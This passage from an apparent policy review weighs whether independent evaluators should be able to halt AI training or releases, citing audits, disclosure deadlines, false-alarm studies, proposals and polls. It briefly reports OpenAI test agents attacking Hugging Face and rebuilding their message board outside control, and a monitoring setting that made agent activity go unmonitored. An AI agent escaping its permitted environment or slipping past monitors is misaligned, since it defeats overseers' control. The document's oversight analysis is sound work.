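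This is good evidence that warnings from people without authority can lead to expensive action when somebody with authority reads them. It is much weaker evidence about an AI evaluator whose report goes only to the developer and the public. The same regulator had authority in both halves of the trial, so the trial doesn't show what honest reports would have achieved without one.

The researchers also tested their four changes as a package. Paying AI evaluators from a common fund might do little by itself, especially while developers still control access. The repeat measurements would be fairly easy to copy by having a second evaluator redo a random fifth of the first one's tests. In Gujarat the whole package cost about $1,300 per factory, and the researchers tentatively put its benefits at $7,300.

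*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes the same group's trial of more frequent inspections by the regulator itself. The regulator doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen half of 960 factories and had to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors had already been visiting the factories they suspected most up to ten times a year, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters. The researchers estimate from a simulation that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

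AI evaluators may gain more from choosing where to look than from making extra visits. METR can set its own priorities within one of OpenAI's training runs, but after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI chose which dates METR and Redwood could examine.

### Naming the companies

The best-known test of whether publicity works without authority in AI dates from 2017, when the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru evaluated three companies' products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. All three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the companies the results that December and published them in February 2018, naming the companies.

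Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test that August and added two companies that the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

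All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced theirs, so the audit very likely influenced those releases. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because nobody had tested their products in 2017 and they may have been improving too. Five companies is also a very small sample, and a better score on one test may not carry over to other uses of face recognition.

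Most importantly, the fix cost the companies little. They seem to have relied mostly on more varied training data, and their products became more accurate overall, which is good for sales. Holding back a model brings a developer no such benefit.

The companies came closer to a halt in June 2020, when IBM left the face-recognition market and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police, Amazon for at least a year. Campaigners and members of Congress had repeatedly cited the audit by then, and it probably helped. But the companies acted during nationwide protests against police violence, and the audit alone had not produced this result in the previous two years.

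Other audits may have had less influence because the auditors asked for less. *AI auditing* (2024), a review of the field, found that academic audits rarely come with demands for concrete change and that their effects tend to appear gradually. A follow-up after seven months would miss some of those effects.

### Deadlines for publication

Computer security offers much more data on publicity. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to repair each one. Under the policy described in Google Project Zero (2019), the team publishes the flaw at the deadline if it is still unrepaired, or 30 days after the repair if the maker fixes it in time. The team cannot order a company to do anything, but unlike most AI evaluators, it can publish without anyone's approval.

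Companies usually meet the deadline. Schoen (2022), a member of Project Zero, reported that they took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier. Only one flaw in 2021 went past both the deadline and a 14-day grace period. The deadlines may have helped, but companies might have become faster anyway, and there is no comparison group because Project Zero applies a deadline to every flaw.

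The improvement also may not have lasted. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* lists that year's reports, and the 37 flaws with a recorded repair time took about 81 days to fix on average. Roughly a third missed the 90-day deadline, most by less than two weeks. Three flaws in BigWave, a component of Google's own phones, took about 200 days, so even the company that employs the team setting the deadline can miss it by months. The mix of products differs from year to year, which makes the averages hard to compare. In July 2025 the team also began to announce, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which company and product it affected, according to Willis (2025). Without a comparison group, the list cannot show whether this helped.

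Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that at any given moment, a company that had yet to repair a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair if the flaw was public. People do not choose at random which flaws to publish, so the result depends on how well the statistics adjust for this. A 2016 post on the blog Shape of Code made a simple plot of data from the study and questioned the popular belief that publicity speeds repairs. Pressure from lawmakers may also matter, since Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, found that companies released repairs faster when they faced such pressure.

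Deadlines will probably achieve less in AI than in software, for two reasons. First, a published software flaw tells attackers how to break in, so the company's customers are in more danger each day until the repair arrives. A published jailbreak works the same way, but a report that a model sometimes deceives its users doesn't make the model more dangerous, so the developer has less reason to hurry. Second, a halt costs more than a repair, because a software company can normally repair a flaw and keep selling the product. Publicity damaging enough to bring about a repair may therefore be far too weak to bring about a halt.

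An evaluator could also offer to keep a problem private if the developer fixes it. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) explains that the body that inspects American accounting firms does not publish the defects it finds in a firm's work if the firm corrects them within 12 months. This protects a firm that cooperates, but its clients never learn of the problem. A 12-month deadline is also far too long for an imminent danger, as is a 90-day one. For a model two weeks from release, the deadline would have to be a matter of days.

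### How AI companies handle reports of flaws

Many AI companies have no clear way to receive warnings from outsiders. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 36% had no channel for reporting security flaws, and only 18% mentioned flaws specific to AI. Those that did generally accepted reports on ways to steal a model (90%) or slip hidden instructions into its input (71%), but seldom accepted reports on jailbreaks (27%) or made-up answers (17%).

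A company might reasonably exclude jailbreaks from a programme that pays for each report, because people can produce endless variations. But an outsider who finds a serious jailbreak may have nowhere to report it. Companies that make the models tended to have clearer policies than those that build products on them.

People who receive a report of an AI flaw also rarely pass it on to others who may have the same problem, according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Someone who discovers a jailbreak that works on five companies' models has to report it five times, on forms that require different information. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, which matters to an employee who fears dismissal.

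These studies cover what companies promise to look at, not what they fix. Piao and colleagues cite one case in which researchers told several companies that invisible characters in a text could mislead their language software. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time. There appears to be nothing for advanced AI models like Project Zero's list, which gives a date for every report and every repair. METR's count of which gpt-oss recommendations OpenAI followed is a rare exception, but it covers only one review. Published reports on outside audits are too inconsistent to fill the gap, and *Frontier AI Auditing* cites analyses suggesting that these reports have become worse.

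### False alarms

If evaluators warn too often, developers may stop listening. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) looked for a similar effect by comparing American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different shares of false warnings. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a similar tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. They concluded that forecasters could not save lives just by warning more readily, because the extra false alarms would cancel the benefit of warning of more real tornadoes.

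Simmons and Sutter had no data on whether people took shelter, and surveys give less cause for concern. Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and found that the actual rate of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they would act on a warning. Most people didn't know the rate and thought the warnings more accurate than they were. An AI developer is unlikely to be so unaware, because it deals with only a handful of evaluators and will probably remember which of them have been wrong.

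Evacuating before a hurricane is a somewhat better comparison for a halt than taking shelter, because sheltering takes only a few minutes while evacuating can mean days of lost wages and a hotel bill. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, surveyed residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether people left. But the residents were protecting their own lives, while a developer that halts mostly protects other people.

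In a laboratory experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so when 25% of the alarms were correct, they answered about 25% of them. This response is understandable but often harmful. An executive who did the same in the earlier worked example would act on 14% of the evaluator's warnings, although society would do best if the executive acted on all of them.

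LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, studied a choice closer to a developer's. Each night, participants decided with advice from a computer whether to pay for salting a town's roads. They paid a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. Both very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, while a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of frost improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

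So an evaluator probably shouldn't withhold a well-founded warning just to protect a good record, and it should say how likely it thinks the danger is. But salting a road is a routine expense, so the study cannot show whether a probability would persuade someone to postpone a product that a thousand people have worked on.

### Advice that contradicts one's own judgement

A warning just before release usually reaches people who already think the model is safe enough. Psychologists have often studied how people treat advice that conflicts with their own view. In a typical experiment, a participant guesses the year of a historical event, sees someone else's guess and may then revise. A participant who moves from 1800 to 1820 after seeing 1850 has given the advice a weight of 40%.

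Bailey and colleagues (2023) combined 129 datasets on 17,296 people in *A Meta-Analysis of the Weight of Advice in Decision-Making*. On average, people moved 39% of the way from their own estimate toward the advice they received. When the adviser and the person advised know equally much, moving about 50% of the way would normally give better answers, so people do listen to advice but give it slightly too little weight.

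Executives at an AI developer may listen less than the average participant in an advice experiment. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own opinion and the more they knew about the subject. *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) found that powerful people took less advice, in a survey of workplaces and in experiments that made some participants feel powerful. The executive who approves a release has power, knows the model well, and hears from the evaluator when the two disagree.

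In experiments reported in *Do We Listen to Advice Just Because We Paid for It?* (Gino, 2008), people followed advice more when they had paid for it than when the same advice was free. A developer might therefore take a paid evaluator more seriously, but payment can also corrupt the evaluator's report, as it did in Gujarat. Disclosing the payment does not reliably prevent this. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), participants estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the participants did not correct for it enough.

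These studies all involved small stakes and questions with a right answer. Participants could also move their guesses part of the way towards the advice, whereas a developer either releases a model on a given day or doesn't. Adding a safeguard when an evaluator has asked for a delay is perhaps the nearest equivalent to moving 39% of the way. The prospect of losing money probably makes people discount a warning more. But a company can reproduce the evaluator's test before deciding, which no participant in these experiments could do.

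### Testing the authority to halt

No published experiment seems to have given some AI evaluators the authority to order a halt and withheld it from others. The closest is *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013), a laboratory experiment based on Aghion and Tirole's theory of authority. Participants playing the boss could keep the right to choose a project or hand it to a subordinate, and both boss and subordinate could pay to investigate the options. Bosses kept the right even when they would have earned more by giving it up. Whoever held the right tended to investigate more than was profitable, and many of those without it investigated too little.

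This agrees with the theory's prediction about who investigates harder. It also suggests that developers would resist sharing authority even when doing so would benefit them. But the participants were choosing between projects for money, and their choices could not harm anyone else.

A better experiment could pair experienced software managers with professional testers and give each pair a series of simulated models. The researchers would know which models were dangerous. They would randomly assign each tester to one of three conditions: the tester can advise the manager privately, can also publish, or can halt the release subject to appeal. A halt would cost the manager very little in half the pairs and most of their bonus in the other half. The researchers would count harmful releases and unnecessary halts, and record how hard the testers worked and how much the managers told them.

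Suppose managers stop 40% of dangerous releases after a private warning, and giving the evaluator authority to halt raises this to 60%. Such an experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about 100 pairs in each condition, each facing one correct warning. Testing whether the effect depends on the cost of halting would take several times as many pairs.

A developer could run a more realistic version on its internal tests, where a pause disrupts little and is reversible. Researchers would plant harmless signs of trouble, such as a scripted agent that tries to contact a dummy server outside its permitted network. An embedded evaluator could pause the work for up to an hour in some tests, chosen at random, and could only alert the staff on call in the others. Researchers would measure the time from the first sign to a pause and weigh it against the hours lost to false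 alarms. This would show whether an outsider with a pause button does better than OpenAI's staff on call did in June 2026. If OpenAI's new 30-minute rule works well, the button might make no difference.

Nobody is likely to randomise the release of a major model. But a developer could write down, before each outside evaluation, when it plans to release the model, which safeguards it intends to add and what finding would change those plans. A third party would hold the document and publish it after the release, together with the evaluator's warning. Readers could then check whether the developer had planned a new safeguard before the warning.

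## Whether evaluators should be able to halt: proposals, objections and opinion surveys

Nobody appears to have given a private AI evaluator the authority to order a halt, so the debate over doing so rests largely on argument and comparisons with other fields. Some people want developers to grant this authority by contract. Others would guarantee evaluators a hearing with people who can already order a halt, rely on audits and publicity, or leave halting to governments.

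### A halt by contract

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control an AI system only if they can stop it while stopping it still makes a difference, a standard that an evaluator who can only inspect and warn does not meet. Amodei had compared Anthropic's embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot stop paying a supervisor who displeases it, and a supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders. Rosenbacke and colleagues want to give embedded evaluators the same protection and powers by contract, without a new law.

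A supervisor's team would work inside each developer with the same access as an employee. Participating developers would pay for the team through a common fund managed by an independent body. Under the draft terms for that body, no contributor may supply more than 20% of the body's own funding, so it would need at least five contributors. The person with the authority to order a halt would not report to the developer's chief executive, and the developer could not dismiss that person.

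A concern would go to a named senior person at the developer, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit for each. If these steps failed, the supervisor could stop a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run that uses more than a stated amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability;
- letting autonomous agents operate outside an isolated test environment.

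The rules would also allow a short emergency stop, which only the independent body could extend, and give the developer a fast appeal. Anyone who overrode a stop would have to publicly record their name and reason. The supervisor would also have to record decisions not to act, because supervisors in other fields have sometimes left strong powers unused.

A short list makes the authority predictable, but it leaves gaps. In the invented case of the coding model that adds hidden logins, the supervisor could not block the release if the model's capability was below the stated level. The list also might not have covered the OpenAI hacking test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI had decided to let those agents out. A supervisor would have had to argue that continuing the test amounted to letting them out.

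The independent body also looks poorly equipped for its job of deciding, probably within days, whether an emergency stop should continue. Under its draft terms, it would not evaluate models, and only one of its five to seven members would come from AI safety research.

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe several ways the arrangement could fail. Exceptions to the supervisor's access might grow until they cover everything important, or the developer might negotiate a list of actions so narrow that it never applies. A formally independent team might still depend on the developer for its jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension.

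The most serious problem with a contract is that a developer can leave it. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that it "binds least when it matters most", because a developer about to lose years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. They want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to insist on supervision, and they expect that supervision will eventually need a law. To protect developers that sign early, the authority to halt training and releases would take effect only when enough other developers had signed.

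They point out that American bank supervision also began as a voluntary arrangement. Before the country had a central bank, the New York clearing house examined its members when rumours spread, and suspended or expelled those that failed. But banks needed the clearing house to settle payments with each other, whereas a developer that left an AI agreement would lose little unless its customers or suppliers cared.

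For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers only to publish who can stop what, how long each model took to build and how long outsiders took to check it. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions.

### Escalation without a halt

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, would leave the decision to halt with the developer but make the evaluator harder to ignore. A named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, would be formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. The developer would publish which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out and why it rejects the rest. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

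The main attraction of giving evaluators a reliable route to decision-makers inside developers is that those people already have the authority to halt work. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board. A reliable route to them might have been enough. Such a route also requires less of a developer than a contract that lets an outsider stop its work, so more developers might agree to it.

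Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this route depends on people who may not act on a warning. The senior employee may want to play down a difficult finding or may lack influence with the board, and the board may not be independent enough to overrule management. The proposal does not specify which concerns are serious enough to escalate. An evaluator who visits only occasionally might not discover until the next visit that the developer has done nothing, which is one reason Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments.

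If the board fails too, the proposal would eventually let the evaluator send a largely unredacted report to a government body. The contract would specify in advance which concerns qualify, such as possible crimes or imminent threats to safety. The government could then investigate or order a repair, so the evaluator could reach someone with the authority to order a halt without having that authority itself.

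They leave this last step out of their recommendations for immediate adoption because developers might refuse to host evaluators on those terms. A report to the government could lead to an investigation, a lawsuit or bad publicity, and a developer can avoid all three by not inviting evaluators in. Companies that volunteer would therefore take on risks that less careful rivals escape. Even a private report may have to be disclosed. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report.

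This concession is realistic, but it removes the outside route exactly when the board sides with management. Charnock and colleagues partly fill the gap by recommending that individual evaluators be free to report serious dangers to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer. That would help a determined person, but it is weak protection against an imminent danger because it relies on someone being willing to risk their career at short notice.

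### Audit and disclosure

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led by Miles Brundage, proposes that private auditors check developers' safety claims using confidential information about their models, security and decisions. The auditors could not order a halt. They would send full reports to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary or a redacted version.

Customers, investors, insurers and others who rely on the audits would press developers to act. Governments would require audits when they buy AI, particularly for health and defence. An audit's conclusions would lapse when their main assumptions stopped being true, for example after a major change to the model. A developer that ignored its auditor could then lose a contract with a hospital even though nobody had ordered it to stop. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their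 accreditation.

Supporters can show that access already leads to repairs. During its March visit to Anthropic, METR found that changing one setting made the monitoring system misclassify agents' activity, so Anthropic was much less likely to monitor it. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR thought the flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Publicity has also led to repairs, as when three companies improved their face-recognition products after an audit named them. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has similarly argued that companies should get the engineering right instead of slowing down, and let evaluators question them as financial auditors do.

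The objection is that these fixes require companies to give up little. No documented AI case shows an audit causing a developer to give up a valuable release. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that an audit comes after the training run. *Frontier AI Auditing* partly answers this by calling for continuous monitoring and new reviews after serious incidents, but a developer could still carry on while the auditor was writing its report.

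The proposal defines four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level, and the upper two levels are not yet feasible. This limits every proposal in this section, because a supervisor deceived by the developer will not know when to order a halt.

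The contributors include employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that could gain work if the idea is widely adopted. They also know better than most people what evaluators can do, and they did not ask for the authority to order a halt.

### A halt held by government alone

A halt can seriously harm customers, employees and investors, while a release can endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Supporters of leaving halts to government think this choice belongs to officials whom voters can remove and courts can overrule. Newman, Raman and colleagues argued in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (2025) that private companies must not be the only ones to decide what is "safe enough". Much of their reasoning also applies to private evaluators such as METR, because they are unelected too.

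Newman and colleagues' argument supports giving a public authority the final word, but also giving outsiders a large part in the decision. They want government, academics and civil society to help set the levels of risk that nobody should accept, and independent bodies to help check whether models are approaching those levels.

A government can also shift the burden of proof to companies. An American slaughterhouse cannot operate unless a federal inspector is present, so the company depends on the inspector, who has less need for evidence against it. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to obtain clearance before training or releasing certain models. This would avoid the problem at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, where regulators in effect had to prove the danger.

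Critics doubt that governments can act quickly and competently enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on the state for expertise, capacity and agility. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board within three days, and an agency with a small technical staff might need that long to identify whom to contact. But governments can hire experts, and their slowness is partly a result of how legislators write the rules, since the law lets a single mine inspector act on the spot.

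An official may also not want to act. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that President Trump wants the spread of AI to continue unfettered and worries about losing the lead over China. If his administration alone could order a halt, even a well-supported warning might achieve nothing.

Even if an evaluator can legitimately halt a model in its own country, it may not have the right to decide for users abroad. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from labelling data to designing tasks, but the published reports don't show it running any models. Kenyans would have little say in a halt ordered in Washington, though it could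 protect them or deprive them of a useful product.

In a talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Chris Painter of METR (2025) recalled an escape clause from the early work on safety frameworks under which the developer, rather than an outside evaluator, would warn the government. It covers a developer that considers the overall danger from AI intolerable but thinks that stopping alone would make matters worse. The developer might continue, but it would notify the authorities, call for state intervention and tell its employees and the public that the risks were now imminent. Painter said that developers' duties in this situation still needed working out. The clause also relies on the developer to raise the alarm while it keeps building.

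### Objections to giving evaluators the authority

**False alarms.** Evaluators will sometimes be wrong, and a mistaken halt can be expensive. In the earlier worked example, halting was better for society even though about six in seven warnings were false, but it would not have been if the halt had cost about seven times as much.

A fast appeal could make accepting a halt the developer's best option, even if it cared only about its own losses. If an appeal cleared every false alarm in a tenth of the time that a full delay would take, the average loss from a halt would fall from 1 unit to about 0.23, compared with 0.7 for ignoring the warning and 0.55 for adding the partial safeguard. The weak point is the assumption that an appeal can quickly tell a safe model from a dangerous one. If it could do so reliably, the evaluator's test would probably not have produced so many false alarms.

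**Loss of access.** Developers may turn away evaluators who can stop their work, or become more secretive, as the theory of authority suggests. A law guaranteeing access would address outright refusal but not secrecy. A right to halt may also achieve little if evaluators do not control the resources they need. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that those who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, data or funding were at most partly independent. Similarly, a supervisor could have the right to halt work while the developer controlled the computers that show what is happening.

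**Capture.** The more power evaluators have, the more a developer gains by winning them over with friendship, future work or a job offer. American law imposes a one-year ban on certain senior bank examiners taking paid work from banks they have examined. AI evaluators could accept a similar rule, but Charnock and colleagues warn that it might make recruitment harder. They also think excluding everyone with past connections to a developer would be impractical because so few people have the expertise.

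**Liability.** Charnock and colleagues recommend legal protection for evaluators who test within the agreed limits and report their findings properly. Evaluators with the power to halt could also be sued over how they use it. A developer might sue over a mistaken halt, and the damages could easily exceed the roughly $71 million in new commitments that METR had received by September. Victims might sue an evaluator who could have halted a dangerous model and did not. Fear of being sued by developers would make evaluators too reluctant to order a halt, while fear of being sued by victims would make them too cautious about approving anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise that people who face too much personal blame choose whatever is easiest to defend, but their list of rules for a supervisor does not include compensation.

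*Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet The Blaze, attacks METR's independence over social ties, largely repeating claims from the New York Post. METR grew out of a research centre led by Paul Christiano, who had shared a house with Amodei and worked with him at OpenAI. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had close ties to effective altruism at university. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Amodei's sister is married to Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and founded Coefficient Giving, a large funder in that movement.

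Some of the article's evidence is weak. It counts staff who came from Oxford University as a warning sign, and it identifies no finding that METR softened. But the concern extends beyond conservative media. David Sacks, who is also a technology investor, has raised it, and METR has acknowledged such ties.

These ties would matter more if evaluators could order a halt. If an evaluator with friends at Anthropic held back an OpenAI model, Anthropic would benefit commercially, and OpenAI could reasonably ask whether those friendships had affected the decision, even if the model was dangerous. A second evaluator could review each halt within a few days. But the field has only a few dozen organisations, so it may be hard to find one that understands the model and has no connection to either company.

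### What experts, staff and the public think

There is little survey evidence from experts. Newman and colleagues cite a survey in which AI experts rated thresholds for intolerable risk among the best ways to reduce large-scale risks from general-purpose AI. Some commented that the thresholds might work only if legitimate third parties identified them. These comments support a role for outsiders in setting limits, but not necessarily in enforcing them.

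No published survey seems to have asked developers' staff whether an evaluator should be able to halt their work. Individual employees have expressed alarm. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused developers of "gambling with our lives". Neither is quoted on evaluators' powers, and people who speak out may not be typical of their colleagues.

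Pollsters have asked the public many more questions, mostly in the United States. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked about both review and blocking. Claims Journal and El Balad's *استطلاع: 86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* report a Quinnipiac University poll. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation in The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) come from groups that campaign on AI policy and may prefer results that show high support. The AI Policy Institute also ran an earlier poll for Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*.

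| Poll | Sample | Proposal or choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 18–19 June 2026 | 1,690 US adults | Require independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% support |
| Verasight, same poll | Same | Let the federal government block a release if the system "is found to pose a risk" | 80% support |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Required or voluntary review | 65% required, 22% voluntary |
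| Americans for Responsible Innovation, published May 2026 | Republican voters | Mandatory testing, voluntary testing or none | 71%, 17% and 12% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 US adults | Require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support |
| AI Policy Institute for Transformer, early 2025 | Americans | Safety requirements, including approval by a government board before deployment | 73% support, 7% prefer no regulation |

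None of these questions was about whether an independent evaluator should be able to halt a release. People who want outsiders to test a model may still want someone else to decide what to do about the results. The 73% in the 2025 poll comes closest to showing support for a veto before release, but a government board would hold that veto, and the question combined it with other safety requirements.

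Verasight's question about blocking assumes that somebody has already established the risk, without specifying who or how large the risk must be. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say if the government and AI companies disagree about safety, only 49% chose the government, while 16% chose the companies and 35% were unsure. So the 80% is probably a poor guide to what people would think of a disputed halt.

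When Verasight asked whether respondents trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Support for the power to block a release differed little by party, at 83% among Democrats and 80% among Republicans, according to a separate Verasight summary.

The wording of a question matters more. The AI Policy Institute (2026) found support between 59% and 78% across eight questions about federal oversight. Support was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models, which the questionnaire described as tests by government experts for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and bioweapons. Asked about a local data centre, 57% would ban it if the alternative was one without AI-specific rules, but only 38% would if the alternative came with safeguards.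 Support for a power to halt might similarly fall if the alternative were a moderate option, such as a duty to publish the warning and respond to it.

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but fewer want it to stop. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% favoured a pause until someone could assess the safety of powerful systems, and 47% favoured slowing down for the same purpose. Only 14% wanted to keep the current pace, and 5% wanted to go faster. However, 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and the poll did not establish which aim mattered more to them. The poll took place after the attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's call for a slower pace, which may have raised concern. The attack cannot explain the results of Verasight's poll, which took place in June.

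Earlier surveys also found support for caution but disagreement about who should be in charge. Gallup reported in 2025 that 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests. 54% wanted the government to write the rules and 53% wanted companies to write them together, so some people evidently chose both. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development, but there was little agreement on who should regulate it (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

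Evidence from outside the United States is older. In 2023 the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned a survey in nine countries on whether independent experts should test powerful AI to make sure it is safe. Agreement ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore. That question, too, covered who should do the testing but not who should act if a model failed.
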